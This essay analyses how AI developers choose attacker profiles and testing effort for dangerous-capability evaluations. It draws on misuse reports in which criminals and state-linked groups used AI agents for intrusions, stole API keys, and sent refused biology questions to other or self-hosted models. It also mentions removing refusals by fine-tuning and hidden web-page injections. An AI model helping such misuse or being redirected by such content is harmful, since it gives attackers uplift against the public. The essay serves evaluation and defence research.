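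The scheme's tiers are wide, with one running from one to six months and another from $50,000 to $1 million. A developer that writes "tier 3" for money and spends $50,000 has matched only the poorest attacker in that tier, so the profile should also include actual figures. The attributes aren't fully independent either, since an attacker with enough money can hire experts and rent equipment. Zhang illustrates the scheme with invented attackers and does not report an evaluation that used it, so nobody yet knows whether it leads to better tests.

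### Two attackers with similar hours

One of Zhang's invented attackers is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology. The researcher works alone on the plan for several months, with less than $1,000 and access to a shared university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They have commercial hacking tools, rented infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million, but they know little about their target and spend no more than a week on the attack.

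Zhang doesn't give their working hours. Suppose that the researcher spends 20 hours a week on the plan for 17 weeks, and that each criminal works eight hours a day for seven days:

Researcher: 20 × 17 = 340 hours

Criminals: 5 × 7 × 8 = 280 hours

An evaluator who considered only hours might use the same test for both, and it would suit at most one of them. The researcher already has most of the relevant knowledge, so a microbiology quiz would reveal little. Zhang suggests testing whether the model can help experts, such as people with doctorates, with planning and logistics over a long task. The criminals lack knowledge of the target, so evaluators should test whether the model supplies it and makes particular attacks possible for people with less skill. Several testers should work on this together over linked sessions.

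Evaluators could reproduce the criminals' schedule almost exactly, since five testers can work for seven days within 20 business days and still have time to prepare and to study the results. They could not fit 17 weeks of work into that period. Four testers could reach a combined 340 hours in a little over two weeks, but they would have no time to wait for a laboratory result, or to abandon an approach after a month and return to the model with a better question.

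The reverse is true of money. Any evaluator can match a budget of under $1,000, but the criminals' budget is harder to match. In April 2026, a million output tokens from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $3. At that price, $1,000 buys about 330 million tokens, $50,000 about 17 billion and $1 million about 330 billion, ignoring input costs. A small non-profit could put in all 280 hours and still give the model far fewer attempts than the criminals could buy.

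Zhang's ratings of these two attackers also appear to contain some slips. The researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the first tier of AI skill, but Zhang assigns the second. The criminals have "intermediate" fluency, but Zhang puts them in the third tier, which is labelled "advanced", and gives their rented infrastructure a tier meant for equipment that the attacker controls. The researcher's rating could change the whole test, because a person in the first tier would use a chatbot with the developer's filters, while a person in the second could run an open-weight model without any. A profile should therefore describe the attacker in plain words next to each tier, so that readers can see when the description and the tier don't match.

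### Typical or worst plausible attacker

A developer also has to choose which kind of attacker its profile should describe. One option is the typical attacker, the kind who would most often try to misuse the model. For a closed model with many users, that is probably an amateur with an ordinary account. Evaluators can imitate amateurs well and recruit real ones for trials, so their conclusions rest more on observation than on extrapolation. The typical attacker is also the right choice for harms that add up, such as thousands of small frauds, because the total depends on how well most attackers do.

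One successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. A test based on the typical attacker measures a result near the middle of the range instead of A, the best result that any relevant attacker will get. Suppose 200 groups try to misuse a model and each has a 1% chance of being both skilled and well funded. The chance that at least one of them is both is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Almost all of these groups are weak, but the developer should still expect to face a strong one. This is a good reason for OpenAI's choice of the "high end".

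Planning for the worst plausible attacker is difficult because "plausible" has no fixed limit. Evaluators can always imagine someone with another year and another $10 million. If they keep adding resources, no test will ever match the attacker, and the developer won't learn which models are safer to release than others.

The strongest attacker may also be the wrong one to study, because uplift depends on what people could already do. Suppose, for illustration, that a model raises a state laboratory's chance of success from 90% to 92%, an amateur's from almost nothing to 1%, and a trained but poorly organised group's from 10% to 40%. The model adds far more danger by helping the group than by helping either of the others, even though the group is neither the richest attacker nor the most skilled. Google DeepMind's policy similarly expects low- to medium-resourced actors to gain the most from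 a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When a threshold concerns uplift, the worst plausible attacker is therefore the one whose chance of causing serious harm rises most.

For each route, a developer can test against both a typical attacker and a worst plausible one, and report the results separately. The less the developer could do after a mistake, the more capable the second attacker should be. Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model and nobody can recall it, so the worst plausible attacker should have at least the fourth tier of AI skill, even if most people who download the model will never go beyond prompts.

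### Leaving out the top state programmes

Developers have good reasons to leave OC5 out of an inability argument. No evaluator can imitate 1,000 specialists who are years ahead of published research and have a billion dollars, so a developer that includes them in the profile can't satisfy the matching rule. RAND also reserves this level for the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. And as Barnett and Thiergart noted, a state with its own experts may gain little from a model that isn't well beyond human ability.

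The case for excluding all states is much weaker than the case for excluding only the most powerful ones. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, so these attackers are not rare or limited to a few targets. Anthropic's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 concerned moderately resourced state programmes, not the most powerful ones. A developer that writes only "we exclude state actors" excludes both groups, although its best reasons apply only to the more powerful one.

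Attackers can also pool resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a group without the means to use a stolen AI technique might sell it to one that has them. A state could give a small group money, equipment or an elicitation method, which would make the group stronger than its own profile suggests.

Excluding OC5 attackers narrows the claim but doesn't make the model any safer against them, so the developer should state the exclusion wherever it states the claim. For OC4, it should either give a separate reason for each route or admit that its tests don't settle the question. The argument that states gain little from the model is least convincing for cyberattacks, where a model that can work alone for hours might replace many of the 100 people such an operation needs.

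## Checking the assumed attacker against known malicious users

Developers can compare their attacker profiles with people who have misused AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on malicious users they have caught, and older studies show how much money and time attackers needed before these models existed. These records leave out many attackers, but they can show that some common assumptions are wrong.

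### Malicious users in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 Google reported that most attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses that nobody had fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Two months earlier, Google had described a criminal who used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign in less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026). The six hours don't include any time the criminal had already spent learning to use the tools.

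Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more detail about who the attackers were. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists seven of its cases. "Blank" means that Anthropic doesn't give the fact.

| Actor | Skill | Team and backing | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Advanced; makes its own tools | Linked to the Russian state; team size blank | Blank | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took mail from at least eight |
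| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Two undergraduates, one with a past internship at a security company; others blank | Several people; backing blank | At least a month | Targeted about 50 organisations, got into two companies and took citizens' records from a government agency |
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Mixed | Several operators, each with their own tools; motivated by money | A few hours for some breaches | Took over a terabyte of data from one company, and the data of about 200 customers from another |
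| Russian-speaking extortionist | Had already broken into booking and finance companies | Apparently one person, motivated by money | About four days for one campaign | Attacked about 30 AI companies but never reached the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Blank | One person; backing blank | One month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Weapons builders in northern Yemen | Experienced with the hardware; used Claude in place of software engineers | A cell of unstated size; backing blank | Blank | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
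| Researcher working on bird flu | Professional scientist | One user, at a credible institution | Several weeks | Got mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis |

Amazon and Magic both assume a cyberattacker with roughly an undergraduate's skill, and the Chinese-speaking group included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. In one month, one of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new software flaws, far more than the students' training would suggest. But Anthropic says little about their colleagues, so the students may have had expert help.

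A clearer example of low skill comes from a year earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware that they probably couldn't have written alone. The sale doesn't show that the ransomware worked well or that the buyers did much damage with it.

The French-speaking hacktivist's skill is harder to rate, but on RAND's scale of people and time, one person working for one month is an OC2 operation, the second-lowest level. The hacktivist still got inside a third of the targets, partly because a free attack framework that anyone can download supplied much of the software for running several AI agents together. Zhang's scale of AI skill puts building such automated workflows in the third of five tiers, but someone in the first tier can now get some of the same benefits by downloading the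 framework.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tooling, such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic concluded that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they combined models and tools into a working system, rather than in technical skill. An evaluator who imitates an amateur by typing questions into a chatbot would not test what this kind of attacker can do.

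Small attackers also had more computing than they could have bought with their own money. The hacktivist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, which give a customer's software access to a paid model. ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from their victims and moved their own work onto them, using one key for about three weeks. Google calls the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, so they have a good reason to steal both. A developer who recorded only the hacktivist's own spending could put this person in the lowest tier for money and greatly underestimate the number of attempts.

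These cases don't measure uplift, because nobody observed the same attackers without a model. Anthropic judges that campaigns like the hacktivist's would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may be right, but ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so some of its affiliates' success may have come from experience.

The Russian group is relevant to the earlier argument that states have little to gain from a model because they have their own experts. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage team. The group had its own capable people and tools but still used AI at every stage of its operations. AI mainly saved it time and labour, since Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. A threat model that counts only new abilities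 as a benefit would leave this group out.

In the weapons and biology cases, the users had more training but achieved less. The Yemeni cell's rocket failed its test, and the cell returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic describes five biology cases involving working scientists, several of them doing state-supported research, and does not claim that any of them meant harm. These scientists resemble Microsoft's expert with a doctorate, or Anthropic's own "expert-backed teams", much more than a novice. Anthropic's filters restricted the bird flu researcher to its weakest class of models, so the limited help this person received is weak evidence of how much a stronger model could help a scientist. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour.

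### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported its best-known case of misuse, an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, carried out up to 90% of the campaign's tactical steps.

That number is the model's share of the steps, not of the labour, so it can't go straight into an attacker profile. If a model did 90% of the labour, ten people could do what RAND expects of 100, and an OC4 operation would need only an OC3 team. But suppose an operation has 1,000 steps. The model does 900 of them, each of which would take a person five minutes, and people do the other 100, which take three hours each. The model has then done 75 of the 375 hours of labour, or 20%.

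Labour saved by the model: 900 × 5 minutes = 75 hours

Labour left for people: 100 × 3 hours = 300 hours

In this invented example, the model did 90% of the steps but saved only 20% of the labour. If the steps left to people had been as short as the others, it would have saved 90%. To know which figure is closer to the truth, an outsider would need to know how long each step would have taken a person.

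AI CERTs reports that some researchers urged caution about Anthropic's account because it had little independent validation. The objection is fair, because Anthropic made the model, kept the logs and wrote the report, so outsiders could not easily check how it had counted the steps or how much work people had done outside Claude. In September 2026 Anthropic said that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

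Google's findings provide a more independent check. In September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. This doesn't contradict Anthropic, which says people still chose the targets and reviewed the results in its recent cases. By November, Google had identified a framework that found and exploited weaknesses without human involvement, and had linked it to activity against French websites. It is now reasonable to assume that a state-linked attacker can automate much of an intrusion, but the 90% figure for this campaign still depends on Anthropic's own account.

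The Russian case is somewhat better supported. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's account appeared, Microsoft published its own report on one of the group's methods. That report confirms part of how the group worked, but not how much Claude contributed.

### Money and time before AI

Zhang's main source on attackers' money is Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, Zhang's examples range from at most $75 for the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament to about $69 million for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000.

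Magic's hypothetical student, with $1 million of computing, therefore has a bigger budget than the September 11 attackers. But a budget that is small in this record may still pay for a lot of model use. At Kimi K2.5's price, $50,000 buys a great many attempts at most tasks.

Zhang takes planning times from the American Terrorism Study, which covers 1980 to 2016. Only 272 of its 1,360 cases had usable information on how long the planning took. Planning took up to 20 days in the shortest quarter of these cases, 21 to 95 days in the next, 96 to 285 in the third, and 286 or more in the longest. It took ten days or less in about one case in five, and no more than three years in 98% of them.

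Zhang gives the interquartile range (the middle half of the cases) as 20 to about 95 days, but by these figures it should run from 20 to about 285 days. The median is about 95 days, so half of the attackers planned for longer than that. Someone using Zhang's range to write an attacker profile could mistake the median for the upper end of normal.

Zhang's figures for cyberattacks come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. In 2025 the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days. About 42% lasted up to a week, and about 12% lasted more than six months.

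The 95 days for terrorists and the 14 days for hackers measure different phases, as Zhang acknowledges, so they don't show that hackers need less time. The terrorism study measures preparation before an attack, whereas Mandiant counts from when the intruder gets in to when someone notices. A hacker who prepares for three months and goes unnoticed for two weeks counts as 14 days in Mandiant's figures. Better monitoring by defenders would also shorten Mandiant's median, even if attackers were as patient as before.

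Neither source measures how long an attacker would spend working with a model. Someone who plans for 95 days might consult a chatbot on one afternoon or practise with it every evening. The planning period is therefore better understood as the time an attacker has for elicitation than as the time they would spend on it.

Even so, it is a useful comparison for the time evaluators get. The period in the EU's Code of Practice is 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. About a quarter of the American plots took less time than that, and the median plot took more than three times as long. SecureBio had GPT-6 Astra for six calendar days, and about four in five of the plots took more than ten.

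### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, which was not a state, spent almost seven times RAND's OC4 budget. Excluding states from a developer's inability argument therefore doesn't exclude every attacker with tens of millions of dollars.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo had $69 million, yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway fell far short of the mass killing it had sought, though it killed more than a dozen people. An evaluator who ranks attackers by budget alone would probably overestimate a rich group that lacks practical laboratory skill.

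But Aum didn't have a capable AI model. If it failed for lack of expertise, a model that supplied some of that expertise might help a group like it more than it would help a state laboratory. The case is a reason to doubt that money is enough, and also to test what attackers with plenty of money but little expertise can do. It is only one case from thirty years ago, so it doesn't show how often such attackers would succeed.

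### Who is missing from the reports

A provider sees only what happens on its own platform, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. So no single company can add up an attacker's total effort. For example, the operators of a service that gave scientists unauthorised access to Claude sent the biology questions that Claude would refuse to other models, where Anthropic couldn't see the answers.

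Attackers who run open-weight models themselves are even harder to see. ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* reports that a group linked to China ran a local model on hijacked cloud computers during a campaign against American medical facilities. Google learned of it by studying the intrusion, since a local model doesn't send users' requests to its developer. Anthropic found a weapons researcher in China who used a self-hosted model alongside Claude. If the researcher had used only the self-hosted model, Anthropic would have had no account to ban.

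Even on their own platforms, companies catch only some malicious users, sometimes with outside help. OpenAI began investigating a scam network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). Skilled attackers can also make their requests look like legitimate work. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated.

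The record of known malicious users could understate the share of experts if experts are harder to catch. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, 950 of them amateurs and 50 experts, and the provider catches 40% of the amateurs but only 4% of the experts. The record would then contain 380 amateurs and 2 experts, so experts would make up about 0.5% of known malicious users, compared with 5% of everyone who misused the model.

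Amateurs caught: 950 × 0.40 = 380

Experts caught: 50 × 0.04 = 2

Experts are 5% of the malicious users but only about 0.5% of those caught. If each expert does 100 times as much harm as an amateur, experts cause 84% of all the harm. A developer that based its attacker profile on the people it had caught would be preparing for amateurs, who cause the other 16%.

These numbers are invented, but influence operations give some real evidence that a few cases can matter far more than the rest. Most of the content Anthropic found in such operations drew little or no genuine engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate operation that seems to have reached fairly small audiences. Two months later, OpenAI disclosed another operation of Russian origin, which used a fake think-tank with real local employees who apparently didn't know whom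 they were working for. This operation probably led politicians in several countries to comment in public. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that it was the first operation OpenAI had rated at the second-highest level of impact since it began publishing such reports. Anyone who had studied only the earlier cases would have underestimated the worst plausible attacker.

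A sample can also leave out rare attackers by chance. If one in 1,000 malicious users were of an especially dangerous type, a random sample of 832 accounts would include none of them more than 40% of the time. Anthropic's 832 accounts weren't a random sample, so the true chance of missing them is probably higher.

In other ways, the reports may make detected attackers look more capable than most of them are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they are not typical. Attackers also exaggerate. The operators of the fake think-tank asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Members of the Cambodian network wrote that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

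Durations are hard to interpret too, because a ban can end a case early. The hacktivist campaign that Anthropic saw lasted a month, but this person might have continued for longer or started again elsewhere. The operator of the scientists' access service returned to Claude within days of a ban.

The reports are therefore better evidence of what attackers can do than of what they can't. One well-documented case is enough to show that a lone attacker can break into 14 organisations in a month. But even if a certain kind of attacker appeared in none of a hundred reports, such attackers could still exist, just as a model can have a dangerous skill that an evaluator failed to elicit.

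### Which assumptions to change

Developers often overestimate how many people and how much formal training a cyberattacker needs. RAND's OC3 team of ten professionals and Magic's $1 million are still sensible worst cases for some routes, but a developer shouldn't treat either as the minimum for a campaign with many victims. A group with much less could be dangerous, and the group in Google's report needed hours, not months, for one damaging campaign. For chemical and biological weapons, developers are most likely to overestimate an attacker's ability to turn a large budget into a working weapon.

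Evaluators seem to underestimate how well otherwise weak attackers can use AI. Their profile of an amateur hacker in 2026 should include a downloaded agent framework, several weeks of experience with it, and the computing power from a stolen corporate account. They can imitate all of this without recruiting anyone unusual. They should also assume that the attacker has more than one model, so a refusal from one delays the attacker only briefly.

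Developers seem to assume too short a planning period for attackers when they base it on the length of their own evaluation. For a physical attack, it is reasonable to assume that a typical attacker plans for three months, since the median is 95 days. For a worst plausible attacker, the assumption should be at least nine or ten months, because a quarter of the American cases took that long or longer. These figures come from before AI. A model might shorten the planning, but an attacker could also use the time saved to make more attempts.

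The companies' reports contain almost no information about several kinds of attacker. They don't establish what a top state programme can do, and they can't count people who work only with open-weight models. The biological cases in Anthropic's report involve scientists whose intentions are unknown, so they can't show whether a novice or an expert is more likely to attempt an attack. They do show that trained scientists want these models enough to evade restrictions, which is a good reason to include experts in the tests. The cases also predate wide misuse of the strongest systems. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. A developer about to release a stronger model therefore can't assume that attackers will gain no more from it than they did from weaker ones.

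## Comparing one-goal attackers with evaluators who cover many risks

Evaluators divide their working hours among many risks, while an attacker can spend every hour on one. Comparing the two sides' total hours therefore makes them look more evenly matched than they are, even when the developer's attacker profile is realistic.

### Hours per route

Suppose ten testers work on a new model for three weeks, at 40 hours a week. They cover four domains, such as biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and have listed five routes in each. After release, five attackers spend 26 weeks on just one of those routes.

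Evaluators in total: 10 × 3 × 40 = 1,200 hours

Evaluators per route: 1,200 ÷ (4 × 5) = 60 hours

Attackers on their one route: 5 × 26 × 40 = 5,200 hours

Ratio on that route: 5,200 ÷ 60 ≈ 87

The attackers have a little over four times as many total hours as the evaluators, but about 87 times as many on the route they chose. If the developer doubled the size of its team, the ratio on that route would still be about 43.

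The attackers may not know which route will work. But even if they split their time equally among all twenty, they would have 260 hours for each, more than four times what the evaluators had.

A specialist team does better because it doesn't have to cover every domain. If the ten testers worked only on biology, each of the five routes would get 240 hours and the ratio would fall to about 22. But real teams often have far fewer hours. SecureBio's three experts spent about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5, which would be less than four and a half hours per route if divided among five routes.

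A developer's figure for total testing effort is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers biology and cyberattacks, but also self-harm, advice to teenagers about eating disorders, harmful requests that include images, and websites that try to hijack the model. Even if the total hours were large, readers would learn little about how much testing any one route to a weapon received. An effort record should therefore give hours by route, with a zero for each route the evaluators listed but didn't test. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) similarly asks anyone who relies on a test to state its budget and the attack pathways it left out.

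### Effort that serves several routes

The figure of 60 hours is too pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that work on one route is useless for the other nineteen. Microsoft's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, mentions fine-tuning, prompt optimisation, multi-agent set-ups, and connecting the model to tools. Evaluators can use a good agent scaffold, or a model whose refusals they have trained away, on many routes.

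If half of the 1,200 hours go into work that helps on every route, each route benefits from those 600 hours plus its share of the other 600.

Evaluators per route: 600 + (600 ÷ 20) = 630 hours

Ratio: 5,200 ÷ 630 ≈ 8

The result depends heavily on how much of the work is shared:

| Share of hours that helps on every route | Evaluators' hours per route | Attackers' hours as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
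| None | 60 | 87 |
| A quarter | 345 | 15 |
| Half | 630 | 8 |
| All | 1,200 | 4 |

Counting the shared hours is fair because the attackers' 5,200 hours also include time spent building tools. But the table assumes that an hour of general work helps each route as much as an hour spent on that route alone. If it helped half as much, the half-shared plan would give each route the equivalent of 330 hours, and the ratio would be about 16.

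How much evaluators can share across risks is uncertain. *FUSE* (2026) presents a modular framework meant to bring question banks, refusal tests and panels of judges under one protocol, so that evaluators need not rebuild them for each domain. The framework has a full module for chemical and biological risks, but its cyber module is only a limited check that the approach transfers. It also leaves out models that work autonomously over long periods, so evaluators would need to build separate tests for those.

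*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an uplift study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, used the same design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Some participants planned without the model, others planned with it from the start, and a third group planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The researchers could reuse this design in every domain but needed participants with a different educational background for each.

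They also needed to test each domain separately, because the results differed. Plans written with the model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A team that tested only biology and assumed the other domains were similar would have missed this uplift. Hours shared across domains therefore help most with general obstacles, such as refusals and poor scaffolding, and much less where the outcome depends on knowledge of the field.

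Evaluators can also rank the routes and spend more time on the riskiest. Suppose they put 80% of their 1,200 hours into the top five, with no work shared between routes. Those five get 192 hours each, and the other fifteen get 16 each. The attackers then have 27 times as many hours as the evaluators on a top-five route and 325 times as many on any other, so the plan depends on an accurate ranking.

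Evaluators have good reason to rank some risks below others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington research organisation, recommends measuring uplift separately for novices, experts, organisations and states. No chatbot can supply an ordinary person with enriched uranium, so evaluators can reasonably spend less time on whether it would help that person build a nuclear bomb. They should spend more time on whether it would help a state with a civilian nuclear industry build one.

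Attackers may prefer a route because evaluators neglected it. In his textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), the security engineer Ross Anderson describes laboratories that test locks and alarms for insurers on a fixed budget of effort. In 2000, a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but set no requirement for bumping, which means opening a lock by striking a specially cut key. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat, and a burglar with such a tool didn't need to spend ten minutes picking the lock.

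### Anderson's two bug hunters

Focus can outweigh even an enormous advantage in total hours. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines a contest over a large software product with a million bugs. Each bug has a mean time between failures of a billion hours, so a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of people with doctorates, and 10 million hours of testing a year.

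With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one of them every 1,000 hours on average.

Bugs found per hour: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 1,000

Paddy's bugs in a year: 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1

Brian's bugs in a year: 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

Brian has found 10,000 of a million bugs, so the chance that he has found Paddy's is only about 1%, even though he has worked 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy.

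In the 2001 paper, Brian instead finds 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. Both figures are ten times higher than the paper's own inputs imply. When Anderson retold the story in the 2008 edition of his textbook, in the chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance*, he corrected them to 10,000 and 1%, which makes his argument stronger.

In the later version, Brian also recruits 50,000 computer science graduates and reaches 100 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says that after ten years, or a billion hours, Brian will have found the attacker's first bug. More exactly, he has about a 63% chance of having found any given bug. By then the attacker has found ten bugs, and the chance that Brian knows about all of them is only about 1%.

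Anderson considers the objection that most bugs don't affect security. If only 1% do, Paddy needs about 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so he recruits 100 volunteers or trades information with other groups. Even then, Brian has 100 times as many hours but only a 1% chance of having found the same bug, because that chance depends on Brian's hours and how hard the bug is to find, not on how many hours the attackers needed.

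In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can concentrate their forces on any bank while the sheriff's men have to defend every one. But he adds that focus helps an attacker only if the attacker is better than the defender at choosing where to look. If bugs are scattered at random, no part of the software is a better place to search than any other. Similarly, the ratio of 87 overstates the advantage of attackers who don't know which route is promising.

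### Why a capability isn't like a bug

Brian has a harder job than an evaluator in one important respect. He has to find the same bug as Paddy, because finding a different one doesn't keep Paddy out. But an evaluator can refute an argument that a model is unable to do something by getting the model to do it by any route.

If there were a million bugs, as in Anderson's example, evaluators who worked for 1,200 hours would have a 70% chance of finding at least one. Even a short evaluation would therefore probably find a danger if a model had thousands of separate ways to be dangerous. Evaluators are most likely to report a false negative when a model has only a few ways to be dangerous and each takes a lot of work to uncover.

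The developer can lose this advantage by responding too narrowly. If evaluators find one dangerous route, and the developer adds a filter for it and claims the model is safe, the developer is in Brian's position, because it has fixed one problem and attackers can use any of the others. Finding one dangerous route should also make the developer less confident that neighbouring routes are safe.

That is because a model's capabilities are related, whereas Anderson assumes bugs are independent. He acknowledges in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that real vulnerabilities aren't. He says that if 90% of them are of one type and a new compiler stops that type, they should count as a single vulnerability. A model that can write working attacks on one kind of software can probably write some for another kind. Work on one cyber route therefore provides some evidence about the rest, and 60 hours per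 route understates what the evaluators learned. But if the model failed on all five routes because of the same bad scaffold, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Anderson also assumes that the bugs exist, so anyone who keeps testing his imaginary product will eventually find one. But a model may have no dangerous capability to find on a given route, and then attackers with 5,200 hours will do no better than evaluators with 60. The ratio of hours shows only how much less the evaluators searched. Estimating the attackers' chance of success also requires knowing how fast that chance grows with effort.

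### Many independent attackers

So far the comparison has involved one group of attackers, but a popular model may have many. If each of n attackers has a probability p of success, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1%, the probability is about 10% for ten attackers, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred.

This exposes a gap in the matching rule. Suppose evaluators have the same skills, money and hours as one of these attackers and try the same route. They also have a 1% chance of success, so 99 times out of 100 they will report that the model failed. But if there are a hundred such attackers, at least one will probably succeed. The premise A ≤ E concerns the best result any attacker gets, and the best of a hundred tries is usually better than one try by someone equally good.

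OpenAI already applies this logic to some tests of its safeguards. In its jailbreak tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of the allowed attempts. An average over attempts can look much more reassuring. In a different test, OpenAI hid malicious instructions in outside content such as web pages, and Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks. If each of 1,000 independent attacks had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one did. The same arithmetic applies to any rare success, including in tests of dangerous knowledge rather than safeguards.

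Attackers' results may not be independent, because they all use the same model and will all fail if it lacks the capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can help at all on some route, and that if it can, each attacker succeeds 2% of the time. Each attacker's overall chance of success is still 1%.

If results are independent: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the capability may be absent: 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

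As the number of attackers grows, the first figure approaches 100%, but the second never exceeds 50%. A developer that is unsure about the model itself will therefore overestimate the chance that at least one attacker succeeds if it uses the simple formula.

Attackers who all download the same agent framework will tend to fail in the same places, so a hundred of them may be equivalent to only a few independent attempts. Attackers with different backgrounds may find things that a uniform team of evaluators wouldn't, even if none of them is better than the evaluators. Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, until a second person tries it and quickly finds several bugs. Attackers can also share what they find. A published technique raises everyone's chance of success, so the first success may lead to many more.

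Assuming hundreds of attackers is realistic for cyberattacks. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year, although these included low-risk users. For biological weapons, the number of attackers is unknown and probably far smaller, so a developer shouldn't use the same n for both.

### Attacks with many steps

The best argument in the evaluators' favor is that most serious attacks have several steps, and an attack fails if any necessary step fails. To show that an attack route won't work, evaluators therefore need to find only one necessary step that the model can't help with and the attacker can't manage alone.

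Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a weapon and a target, and asked for plans covering the remaining stages, from acquiring materials to evading defences. Experts judged how likely each stage was to succeed, and how likely the whole chain was. A chemical or biological attack had five such stages. If the stages were independent and an attacker had an 80% chance of success at each, the whole attack would succeed 33% of the time. At 50% per stage, it would succeed about 3% of the time.

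There is some evidence that later steps stop people who have managed the earlier ones. In one study described by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on completing a task with several stages. That trial used models from mid-2025, and its result doesn't prove that AI had no effect. Still, the two results suggest that evaluators who test only written plans could overstate the danger.

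Extra time weakens this protection because an attacker can retry a failed stage. Suppose each of the five stages has a 50% chance of success, and the attacker can try each one up to three times.

One try per stage: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

Up to three tries per stage: (1 − 0.5³)⁵ ≈ 51%

Evaluators with time for only one try at each stage would usually see the attack fail, while an attacker with several months, and so time for three tries, would succeed about half the time. This applies only if the attacker can try again after failing. A group that has to buy controlled materials again, or whose first attempt alerts the target, may not get three tries.

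A low chance of completing the chain is also less reassuring when there are many attackers. If 50 attackers each have an independent 3% chance of completing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. When evaluators multiply the success rates of the steps, they should leave out any step that a trained attacker can do without the model.

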